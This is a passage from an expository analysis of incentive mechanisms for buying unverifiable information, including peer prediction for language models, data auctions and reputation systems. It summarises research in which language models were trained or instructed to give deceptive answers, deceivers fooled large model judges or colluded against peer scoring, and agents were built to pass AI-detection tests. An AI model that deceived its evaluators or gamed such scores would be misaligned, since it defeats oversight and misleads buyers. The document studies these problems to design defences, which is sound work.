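The payment rewards whatever the two reports have in common, whether it comes from the weather or the voyage number. The voyage number earns more because both sellers can read it without error. Copying the voyage number is also an equilibrium, because a seller that returns to honest forecasting while its peer keeps copying expects a payment of −0.034 and has to pay for the forecast.

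The payments become substantial once the shipper scales them to cover the forecasting cost of 3. Against an honest peer, a lazy seller does best by staying silent on every voyage, which earns −0.019. Honest work earns 0.053 more, so the shipper must multiply all payments by about 57. Each seller then earns 12.7 per voyage from copying the cue and 1.9 from forecasting honestly, before any fixed fee.

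### When the buyer does not know the probabilities

A real buyer seldom has the table of probabilities. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) works without it by asking each participant for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than participants predicted.

Suppose many honest sellers forecast the same voyage. A seller with a storm forecast expects half of the others to warn, while a seller with a calm forecast expects 24% to warn. On a stormy day, 80% warn, but the average prediction (a geometric mean) is 43%. Each seller who warns therefore earns ln(0.80/0.43), or 0.62, and each who stays silent loses 1.0. On a calm day, a seller who warns loses 0.31 and one who stays silent earns 0.13. A seller with a storm forecast considers both kinds of day equally likely, so warning is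 its best answer. Prelec's original guarantee requires an unlimited number of participants, but later variants work with small groups.

Another approach estimates the probabilities from the reports themselves, over many tasks. One such score, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, attribute to Shnayder and colleagues, pays 1 for agreement on a task and subtracts the rate at which the two sellers would agree by chance, judging by how often each gives each answer elsewhere. A third possibility is the determinant of the table of joint reports. For the storm sellers this is

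P(both warn) × P(both silent) − P(only the first warns) × P(only the second warns)

The next table gives the expected score under each rule. "Learned log ratio" means the buyer fills in the table from the sellers' actual reports over many voyages.

| What both sellers do | Log ratio, honest table | Learned log ratio | Agreement minus chance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast honestly | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.115 | 0.058 |
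| Warn at random on 32% of voyages | −0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never warn | 0.117 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always warn | 0.446 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the voyage number | 0.223 | 0.627 | 0.435 | 0.218 |

Scores that use many tasks fix a serious flaw of the original table, under which two sellers that always warn would earn the most. They don't fix the problem of the copied cue, which still pays almost four times as much as honesty under the last two rules, and 18 times as much when the log ratio is learned.

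The truth serum does better against this cue. If all the sellers know that the voyage number calls for a warning, they all predict unanimous warnings, and an answer that is exactly as common as predicted earns nothing. But the sellers could choose a cue that each sometimes misreads, such as a blurred photograph of the harbour. Their reports and predictions could then have the same statistics as honest forecasts, and any rule based only on those reports and predictions would pay the same amount for both.

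Gao and colleagues turned this idea into a general proof. It covers every rule that pays on reports alone, requires no knowledge of how the sellers' information is distributed, and works for any group of three or more. For each such rule, there are situations in which all participants would be better off reporting an effortless cue than doing the work. The proof supposes that two signals share the same statistics, of a kind the rule pays for, but one is relevant and takes effort to obtain, while the other is irrelevant and takes none. The rule pays equally for both, so everyone prefers the effortless one.

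A buyer can partly defend itself if it can name the cue. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) proposes asking participants to also report the signals that take little effort to obtain, and paying for agreement that those signals don't explain. In its example of graded essays, these signals are length and writing style. For the part of the payment that concerns quality, a grader who judges quality earns 2.8 times as much as one who looks only at style. In the storm market, a shipper that allowed for the voyage number would pay the copiers nothing extra and the honest sellers their usual 0.034, but sellers could still use a cue that the shipper hadn't thought of.

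### A small model as the predictor

These formulas suit answers such as "warning" and "silent", which the buyer can count. An AI seller usually delivers paragraphs, and no two of them match. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get round this by having a language model estimate the probabilities. For each question, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Several *participant* models answer independently.
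2. The algorithm takes one participant as the source and another as the target. A separate model, the *expert*, reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question.
3. The algorithm computes the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual answer, once with the source's answer in view and once without it.
4. The source earns ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer). The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert.

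This method applies the learned log ratio to free text. The expert only has to judge whether one answer helps it predict another, which it can do without knowing the right answer.

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning they have the same beliefs about how everybody's answers are related. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payment. The claim about other equilibria relies on the standard result in information theory that altering an answer cannot make it more informative about somebody else's.

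This theorem covers only strategies that turn a participant's own answer into a report, so the copied cue doesn't contradict it. The storm sellers cannot raise the mutual information above 0.034 by garbling their forecasts, but that limit doesn't apply to the voyage number, which isn't a garbled forecast.

#### What the experiments found

The main training experiment used the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B and 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. Qiu and colleagues first trained the model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The participants were four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although it used no information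 about which answers were right. Training on a model judge's verdicts restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

A second set of experiments compared how well peer scores and judges' scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because its false answers were too convincing for them to detect. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can guess the target's answer unaided, while a weak one has to rely on the source. A false source therefore makes the weak expert's guess worse, which widens the difference between the scores for honest and deceptive answers.

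The same effect makes peer prediction a poor choice for a buyer that has a strong model. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the correctness of individual answers by four participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 0 means no relation.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
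| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain why the largest expert gave higher scores to wrong answers. They suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, but a buyer of unverifiable information may not have such questions.

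The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a problem for an information market, because the method worked best in subjects where a buyer could often check the answer some other way. A judgement about the wording of a contract, for example, is probably closer to the humanities than to physics.

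### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant score. One model generates answers, and three others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. The rule splits a batch of questions into two halves. For each pair of discriminators, it makes a two-by-two table for each half, counting how often each combination of labels occurs, and multiplies the two tables' determinants. A discriminator's payment is the sum of these products over its peers. Multiplying the determinants keeps the expected payment from being negative, since both should have the same sign. It also magnifies the advantage of a copied cue, which would pay 14 times as much as honesty in the storm example.

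Chen and colleagues prove that with at least two discriminators and four questions, honest labelling is each discriminator's best strategy whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the questions in a batch are alike, that each discriminator uses the same strategy on all of them, and that the discriminators' labels are independent given the true answers. The result therefore doesn't cover cases where discriminators follow a shared cue.

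In the experiments, an algorithm adjusted the discriminators' label probabilities over ten rounds to increase their payments, and a majority vote decided each answer. All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The table compares the majority vote with the best of four other selection methods and with the best single discriminator before the game.

| Test | Best other method | Best single discriminator | Vote after the game |
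|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

On the first three tests, the gain over the best single discriminator is smaller than the gain over the other methods, though still large on MMLU, at 8 points. On GPQA, all the figures are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The discriminators also ended up with similar individual accuracies. On ARC-Challenge, these rose from 57%, 60% and 83% to between 85% and 86%.

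The experiment shows that models can pool what they know without an answer key, but not that the payments deter dishonest sellers. No discriminator had a reason to mislead, and the algorithm, not the models, chose how to respond to the payments. The proof that the process converges on honesty also assumes that every discriminator starts near an honest strategy and stays there, so it doesn't explain why sellers would settle on honesty when a more profitable equilibrium exists.

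### Sellers with different beliefs

The original scheme works only if the seller and the program agree on what the seller's report implies about its peer's report. Suppose one storm seller has noticed that its peer warns on half of calm days, while the rate in the shipper's table is still 20%. Even when its own forecast indicates calm, it expects the peer to warn 52% of the time. Warning then earns it 0.083 and staying silent loses it 0.103, so it warns anyway.

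Miller and colleagues suggest letting participants report such knowledge separately. They also warn about participants who can guess what a particular peer will think. In their example, an economist on a grant panel who knows some computer science is tempted to report what the computer scientists will say.

Qiu and colleagues' second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes that participants' and experts' beliefs are independent draws from one population, and that two quantities are bounded: I₀, which limits how strongly any two answers can be related, and L₀, which limits how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. Honesty is then within ε of each participant's best expected payment, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

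(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

where |A| is the number of possible answers. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, four possible answers, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,470 participants and as many experts. An ε of 0.1 is also three times what an honest storm seller expects to earn, so it would leave plenty of room for profitable lies. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,000 of each. The formula gives a number that is enough, and fewer may do, but the experiments with two to four participants rest on their own results and not on this theorem.

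### Copies of one model

AI sellers may share more beliefs than human reviewers do, because they learned from much the same text. This helps satisfy the assumption of a shared prior but undermines the assumption that their errors are independent. Chen and colleagues defend independence by arguing that the discriminators run and process their inputs separately. Separate runs prevent the models from passing messages but not from sharing mistakes, as measured error correlations of about 0.7 show. A shared misconception can therefore lead models to agree on a wrong answer without coordinating.

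Suppose two copies of one model sell the storm warning. Each is still right 80% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.7. Under the learned log ratio, each copy earns 0.32 when the other is its peer. A forecaster that has its own buoys and is right 90% of the time earns only 0.067 when its peer is one of the copies. A buyer that used these payments to decide which sellers to keep would drop the most accurate one.

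Both copies report honestly in this example and have no incentive to do otherwise, but the payment is flawed because it rewards them for being alike.

Qiu and colleagues also worry that their scores might only measure how closely an answer resembles the majority's. They tested this with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, drawn from three model families (Mistral, Llama and Gemma). Weak experts again recognised deception better than strong ones, and the same happened with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback. Resemblance to a majority therefore can't be the whole explanation. Honest answers from different families could still share errors, which this test doesn't measure.

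The sellers' reports must still be related to each other, but only because each depends on the truth. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that tried to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. An AI reviewer rejected the design because it scored each grader against a quantity unrelated to what that grader had seen, so a grader who always gave the same report would score at least as well as an honest one.

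### Collusion

The storm sellers can settle on the voyage number without a secret agreement. One operator might run both accounts. Two copies of the same model, each instructed to maximise its payment, might also pick the same cue because they reason alike, although neither of the language-model studies tested this.

Miller and colleagues recommend choosing each participant's peer at random after the reports are in, but this gives only limited protection against collusion. If a ring of sellers follows the voyage number and everyone else is honest, only about a fifth of a member's possible peers need to belong to the ring for that member to earn more than it would by reporting honest forecasts. When the payments are scaled by 57, the saved cost of forecasting also matters, and the threshold falls to about one in twenty.

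Another proposal is to balance the budget, so that each participant's payment comes from another participant. Collusion then can't make everybody better off, though a ring might still profit at the expense of the rest. An outside expert could also examine the product when the reports show unusual patterns.

Larger payments can outweigh a seller's outside interest if its peer is honest. If the insurer pays one storm seller 5 for each hedge, a payment scale of about 64 is enough to make honest forecasting more profitable than always warning. But the insurer can pay both sellers. Under the original table, two sellers that always warn would then each earn 28.6 from the shipper on top of their commissions. Under the learned log ratio, they would earn nothing from the shipper, but the commission of 5 would still exceed the honest seller's profit of about 0.8.

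Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only participants that deceive independently, and the researchers call collusion an open problem. In experiments, they varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when there was one deceiver, but lower when there were two or three. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three. With this smaller expert, a participant that switched from deception to honesty on its own also tended to raise its score, whatever the others did.

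These deceivers had instructions to write convincing falsehoods but no instructions to coordinate. Deceivers who agreed on their answers in advance would be easier for an expert to predict, so they should score better.

Experiments with people are also inconclusive. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully under such payments and one in which participants colluded on uninformative reports.

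### Checking a few answers

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose checking a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator, who may be imprecise but must not be biased. A buyer of judgements about contracts, for example, could ask a lawyer to read one contract in ten. The buyer would pay the seller according to how well its judgement matched the lawyer's in those cases, and a fixed amount in the others.

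Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction for the unchecked reports makes matters worse, even though it uses information that would otherwise be wasted. Their proof covers every rule of the general type that they found in the literature. If the buyer pays a fixed amount for unchecked reports, each seller has only the next check to consider, and honesty can be its best strategy whatever the others do. If the buyer pays for agreement with peers instead, the checks must also outweigh what a group of sellers can earn by coordinating on a cue, so the buyer needs at least as many checks and gets a weaker guarantee. Gao and colleagues used their own system of checks without peer payments to grade students' work in a large class for three years.

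Checking the weather can also be cheaper than paying for agreement. If payments can't fall below zero, the lowest peer payments that make honest forecasting worthwhile are 35.4 when both sellers warn of a storm and 16.7 when both are silent, or 14.3 per seller on average. Payments based on the weather average 8. If the shipper can learn the weather on only one voyage in ten, it can pay ten times as much on those voyages and nothing on the rest, which still averages 8 as long as the seller doesn't know in advance which voyages count. For a single seller, checking therefore costs less than peer payments unless each check costs more than about 63. The same comparison applies, with smaller amounts, to a five-cent lookup, where the trusted evaluator is usually the largest expense.

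## Statistical tests of delivered data

Unlike a single forecast such as "storm likely", a dataset often contains evidence of its own accuracy, because a buyer can measure how widely the readings scatter. If the shipper's agent buys wind readings to estimate the average wind speed on a new route, it can use their scatter to check the seller's claim about their precision. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) built an auction around such a check in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*.

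### An auction for data of known quality

Each seller has an *error per sample*, V, which here is the variance of one wind reading around the true average. With n readings, the expected squared error of the estimate is V/n, so a smaller V means better data. The buyer wants to minimise

βV/n + pn

where p is the price per reading and β is the amount the buyer would pay to reduce the squared error by one unit. If the buyer knows every seller's V but not its costs, the auction runs as follows:

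1. Each seller bids a price per reading.
2. The buyer multiplies each bid by the seller's V to get a *score*, the price of a unit of information. The lowest score wins.
3. The winner receives s₂/V per reading, where s₂ is the second-lowest score.
4. The buyer purchases V√(β/s₂) readings, the best quantity at that price.

Suppose β is 10,000 and prices are in cents. Seller A's readings cost it 2 each and have a variance of 8. Seller B's cost 5 and have a variance of 5. If both bid their costs, A's score is 16 and B's is 25, so A wins although its data are noisier. The buyer takes 160 readings at 3.125 each, for a total of 500. A spends 320 to produce them and makes a profit of 180.

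A earns the same profit from any bid below 3.125 and loses the contract with a higher one. B could win by bidding below 3.2, but it would then receive 3.2 for readings that cost it 5. Bidding the true cost is therefore the best strategy for both sellers, whatever the other seller bids. The buyer's total loss from error and payment is 1,000. It would be 800 if the buyer knew A's cost and could pay exactly that.

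### When only the seller knows the quality

If the buyer must rely on the sellers' claims about V, exaggeration is profitable. The total payment, √(βs₂), doesn't depend on the winner's claim, but the number of readings falls with the claimed variance. If A claims a variance of 4, it still receives 500 but delivers only 80 readings, so its profit rises to 340 and the buyer's squared error doubles. B could also take the contract from an honest A by claiming a variance of 3, although B's information costs more to produce.

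Hu and colleagues add a test after delivery. The buyer estimates the variance from the readings and pays nothing if the estimate is higher than the seller claimed, so a seller that fails the test loses what it spent collecting the data. If the buyer could measure the variance exactly, honesty would again be the seller's best strategy.

With a finite sample, the test has to be lenient enough to allow for sampling error. The sample variance of honest readings exceeds the true variance about half the time, so a strict comparison would fail about half of all honest sellers. An honest A would then expect to lose money and might stay out of the auction. The table shows A's expected profit when the readings follow a normal distribution and the lenient test passes an honest seller 95% of the time.

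| Variance A claims | Readings delivered | Profit, no test | Chance of passing lenient test | Expected profit, lenient test | Expected profit, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 340 | 0.5% | −157 | −160 |
| 6 | 120 | 260 | 27% | −106 | −230 |
| 7 | 140 | 220 | 69% | 63 | −206 |
| 8 (true) | 160 | 180 | 95% | 155 | −62 |
| 9 | 180 | 140 | 99.8% | 139 | 80 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | almost 100% | 100 | 95 |

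Under the lenient test, A's best claim is about 8.2, which earns 157, barely more than A would earn by telling the truth. A does best under the strict test by understating its quality and claiming about 9.6.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each seller can slightly overstate its variance and cost, make no loss on average, and earn almost as much as it could with any other report, whatever the other sellers do. The proof excludes sellers whose cost or variance is at the permitted maximum. The overstatements and the possible gain from a better report shrink towards zero as the buyer purchases more data, so honesty is nearly, but not exactly, optimal in large purchases. With well-behaved tests, the overstatements and the gain shrink at least as fast as √(log N / N), where N is the smallest number of samples the buyer might purchase. This factor is 0.18 for 160 samples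 and 0.025 for 16,000.

They also simulated ten sellers of human labels for images. The buyer could count the labels but not tell whether a seller had reused some of them. Without a test, sellers profited most by claiming the highest quality allowed. With a test, the most profitable claim was close to the truth, and it was closer under the lenient test than the strict one. The simulation calculated what a seller should do, so it does not show what AI sellers would do.

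### What the test misses

A seller that fails the test loses what it spent collecting the data, so one that invents its readings has nothing to lose unless it has posted a deposit. It could claim a variance of 1, generate 20 random numbers with slightly less scatter, and collect 500 cents. The numbers would pass because the test measures scatter, which the seller can choose.

The test also fails to detect bias. A buoy that always reads half a knot too high adds 0.25 to the squared error, five times the error the shipper paid for, and further readings don't reduce it. Selecting readings can even make the data look better, because similar, alarming readings from three buoys scatter less than the readings from all ten would. The auction works only if every seller's data centre on the truth, and the shipper buys from only one seller, so it has nothing to compare the data with.

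Small purchases also weaken the test. Suppose β is 25, so that the shipper wants eight readings from A for 25 cents. If A claims a variance of 4, it delivers four readings, passes the lenient test 73% of the time and expects a profit of 10.2, compared with 7.75 if it were honest. At the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents, the same rules would buy fewer than two readings, which is too few to estimate a variance.

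The buyer may also cheat. Hu and colleagues assume that the buyer keeps the data when a seller fails the test, so a buyer that runs its own test could save 500 cents by falsely reporting a failure. To prevent this, a neutral party would have to run the test and hold the payment.

### Comparing data with other sellers' data

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that standard statistical comparisons of each seller's data with everyone else's can reward fabrication. Such comparisons apply payment by agreement to datasets and are the obvious defence against invented readings. In a simulation with yes-or-no data, a seller could improve its result on each of three common tests by adding invented observations. Fake data can smooth out the chance variation in a small honest sample and bring it closer to the pooled data.

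Their rule sets aside one observation from the other sellers' data and uses the seller's submission to make the best estimate of what share of the rest of the pool lies below that observation. The seller's penalty is the squared error of the estimate. Because the rule already makes the best use of honest data, a seller can't improve the estimate by altering them. Honest submission is therefore an equilibrium, and submitting more genuine data lowers the expected penalty.

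This exact version requires the buyer to know how likely different distributions were beforehand. A simpler version does not, but its guarantee is weak. For continuous data, it limits the gain from lying to one and a half times an honest seller's expected penalty. Since penalties cannot be negative, no lie could gain more than the expected penalty anyway.

Experiments provide the better evidence for the simple version. Clinton and colleagues had a small Llama model write fake sentences based on a seller's 500 real ones. When the seller submitted both, its average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Fake flower pictures from an image generator also raised the penalty. The standard tests caught these fakes too, and neither generator was set up to pass the comparison.

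### Fakes made to pass

Sellers in the market for human survey answers can try to pass off AI answers as their own. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 tests for AI into a survey. They kept the five that caught commercial AI agents but rarely flagged people. Of respondents watched in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

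Zhang and colleagues then asked outside experts to build agents that could pass the tests. Six agents whose designers had not seen the survey failed every time. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid $1. Such fakes are therefore unprofitable in low-paying surveys for now, though this could change with the price of AI and the value of the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests often, since knowing them let the seventh agent pass.

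For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) had recruited 250 people from Prolific and Mechanical Turk a year earlier. They estimated that under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for at least one written answer. The Mechanical Turk figure is higher than 41% partly because it includes people who only had AI polish their own words. In both studies, typing and pasting behaviour was among the best evidence of language model use. Buyers may therefore learn more from records of how a seller produced its data than from the data itself, although a seller that knows which records the buyer checks can fake them.

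Buyers of more expensive human judgements have the same problem. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for submitting AI-written work. Reviewers of that work are told not to use AI detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and not to explain their suspicions, because explanations would make AI use easier to hide. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. A test for AI use would not flag those answers, because a person chose them.

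### Paying for measured contribution

The main alternative is to train a model on the data and pay each seller for how much its data improves the model's accuracy. Sellers then earn little from invented or biased readings, provided the buyer has its own reliable data to test the model on.

The simplest measure, *leave-one-out*, is the accuracy the model loses when the buyer removes one seller's data. It fails when data overlap. If A and B sell identical readings, removing either one changes nothing, so both earn zero. *Data Shapley* (2019) instead uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a seller's contribution over every order in which the sellers could join:

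φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ G(T with i) − G(T) ]

M is the number of sellers, G is the gain in accuracy from a set of data, and the sum runs over every group T of the other sellers. If A and B have identical data, each gets half, because whichever joins first supplies the whole gain.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every possible group of sellers, about a thousand groups for 10 sellers and a billion for 30. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed approximations. Sampling random orders of sellers also works but still takes many model evaluations.

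Sellers can also tune their data to this measurement. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) considers sellers that manipulate one family of valuation scores without knowing the exact algorithm. *SecDVA* (2026) proposes a cryptographic valuation before purchase that hides the seller's data, the buyer's test data and the model from the other side. This is partly because a seller that saw the test data could inflate the measured value of its own data.

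### Copies and split accounts

*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) shows that a seller can raise its Shapley payment by listing the same data twice. If sellers A and B offer identical data, each earns half the revenue. If A then lists its data again under another name, each of the three listings earns a third, so A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 although the model is no better. When sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and prevent this, because A's two listings look just like those of two honest sellers.

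The table applies several rules to this example, with a total gain of 1.

| Rule | A before copying | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Shapley, halved for each identical listing | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley in order of production | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second row is the fix in *A Marketplace for Data*, which reduces payments according to how similar each listing is to the others. Sellers no longer earn more by copying their data, but honest sellers with similar data receive less, and A can still copy its data to hurt B. The Banzhaf value, which *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends, gives every group of other sellers equal weight. Its payments don't always add up to the total gain, and scaling them up to match it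 in this example would give A two thirds again.

The last row follows *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), which values original data before anything derived from them. An exact copy then adds no value and so earns nothing, though a useful transformation can still earn something. This protects B completely but requires a trustworthy record of which data came first.

Without such a record, a buyer can group near-identical items and pay for each group once. Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested this in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* with eight simulated sellers of 60 examples each. Under ordinary Shapley payments, a seller that duplicated examples across false accounts raised its pay to 1.74 times the honest level. Grouping cut this to 0.96 times, and the result was the same when the copies were slightly altered. The buyer still needs a rule for sharing a group's payment.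 If A and B honestly hold the same data and A opens a second account, an equal split between accounts again gives A two thirds.

Grouping is also sensitive to how similar data must be to count as a copy. In a test on news text, it worked when the required similarity was 0.90 or lower and failed at 0.95. With images, it worked at 0.90 and above. If the threshold is too low, grouping merges the data of unrelated honest sellers, which can make false accounts more profitable than they were without grouping.

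A seller can also divide its data between accounts without copying anything. Suppose a forecast works only with readings from three buoys, two owned by seller A and one by seller B. A earns half the value if it uses one account and two thirds if it puts each buoy in its own account, because every account is equally indispensable. In the simulation, splitting data between three accounts raised a seller's Shapley pay to 1.60 times the honest level, and grouping by similarity did not reduce it (1.61). Pay returned to the honest level only when the accounts' owners were known.

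Burnat and Davidson show that a charge for each account limits this kind of splitting. In the three-buoy example, A's second account earns it another sixth of the forecast's value. If A could divide its data further and every part were still necessary for the forecast, a third account would earn it only another twelfth. With a charge of 10% of the forecast's value for each extra account, A would therefore profit from opening a second account but not a third.

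## Reputation when identities are cheap

A buyer that cannot get its money back after a misleading signal can still refuse to buy from the seller again. This threat works if the seller would lose more in future business than it gains by misleading now, and if it can't return under another name.

### When future business keeps a seller honest

The storm seller with an insurer's commission earns 1.6 per voyage if it forecasts honestly and 8 if it skips the forecast and always warns. Suppose that after each voyage, customers have a probability q of catching a seller that always warns, and that once they catch it they never buy from it again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the seller gives to the next voyage compared with the present one. This weight is lower when the seller is more impatient or the next voyage is less likely to happen. For example, a perfectly patient seller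 whose customer has a 10% chance of leaving the route after each voyage has a d of 0.9.

An honest seller expects a total of 1.6 + 1.6d + 1.6d² and so on, which adds up to 1.6/(1 − d). A misleading seller makes its next sale only if nobody has caught it yet, so its total is 8/(1 − d(1 − q)). Honesty pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

q ≥ 4(1 − d)/d

The 4 is the extra profit from misleading (6.4) divided by the profit from honesty (1.6). The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to the more cautious seller described earlier. That seller makes the forecast but also warns after a fifth of its calm forecasts, and it earns 2.3.

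| Weight on the next voyage, d | Detection rate needed, constant warnings | Detection rate needed, occasional false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

If d is below 0.8, no detection rate is high enough to deter a seller from issuing constant warnings, because a single misleading sale earns more than all the honest business the seller can expect. A seller that is about to close has a d of zero, so a long, spotless record doesn't protect its last customers.

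### Lies that look like honest mistakes

The condition assumes that buyers never drop an honest seller by mistake. If they do so with probability h after each voyage, honesty is worth less and the condition becomes

q ≥ 4(1 − d)/d + 5h

Suppose the shipper drops a seller after its first false alarm. This catches a constant warner on 80% of voyages, but it also drops an honest seller on 16% of them. At d = 0.9, the detection rate would have to be 0.44 + 0.80, or 1.24, for honesty to be the better strategy. A rate above 1 is impossible, so the seller does better by always warning.

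A more patient shipper would keep a record of warnings and weather and compare it with what an honest seller would produce. The cautious seller is hard to catch this way, because it takes more than 50 voyages on average before the record favours cheating over honesty by 20 to 1. At d = 0.9, a punishment 50 voyages away has almost no weight (0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005), so this seller would cheat. It would stop only if d were about 0.98.

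*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies advisers in this position, such as financial gurus whose announcements move prices. It extends Sobel's 1985 model to advisers whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because the public cannot tell a lie from an honest error, an opportunistic adviser can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain that the adviser is lying.

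The storm example shows how a seller can repair its reputation between lies. Suppose the shipper puts the odds that a seller is honest rather than cautiously dishonest at 9 to 1. A false alarm is 1.8 times as likely from the dishonest seller, so it cuts the odds to 5 to 1. A forecast without a warning, followed by calm weather, is 1.25 times as likely from the honest seller. After three of these, the odds are back above 9 to 1, and the seller can risk another false warning.

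Reputation can also distort what honest sellers report. If buyers judge sellers by the number of wrong calls, a seller that puts the probability of a storm at 0.4 does better by staying silent, because a warning would be wrong 60% of the time and silence only 40%. But the shipper wants the warning, because hedging pays when the probability is above 0.3. Buyers can avoid this problem by using a proper scoring rule to score the probabilities that sellers report.

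Buyers differ in how well they can detect lies. Horner and Onuchic show in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) that judges with more precise information of their own are more likely to recognise which source is the real expert. A shipper with a few buoys would therefore gain more from a market with doubtful sellers than a shipper with none, and competition between such sellers may widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed buyers.

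### What a new name costs

If a seller can open a new account for nothing, detection costs it nothing. It earns 8 on every voyage, whatever q is. If a new identity costs F, and the seller pays this each time buyers catch it, it earns an average of 8 − qF per voyage. Honesty then requires

qF ≥ 6.4

With a detection rate of 0.44, F must be at least 14.4. A shipper who drops sellers after five warnings in a row achieves a rate of roughly 0.2, which raises the minimum F to 32.

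Honest newcomers also have to pay F. At d = 0.9, a lifetime of honest selling is worth 16, so a fee of 32 would keep honest sellers out. A fee can deter cheating and still admit honest sellers only if q is at least 4(1 − d), or 0.4 here. Buyers would need almost the same detection rate if names were permanent, so a fee can make up for cheap names but not for poor detection.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation is possible without a fee. In their model, random pairs of players meet in each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everybody can see the full history of every name. In each round, a fraction α of players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives.

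When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If new names are free, an offender can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. One deterrent is for everyone to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or one malicious player ends cooperation for the whole community.

A sturdier convention makes newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Established players follow the convention because they would have to pay the dues again if they started over under a new name. Genuine newcomers suffer too, however. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the chance that a player leaves in each round. If players stay for ten rounds on average, the payoff is 0.95.

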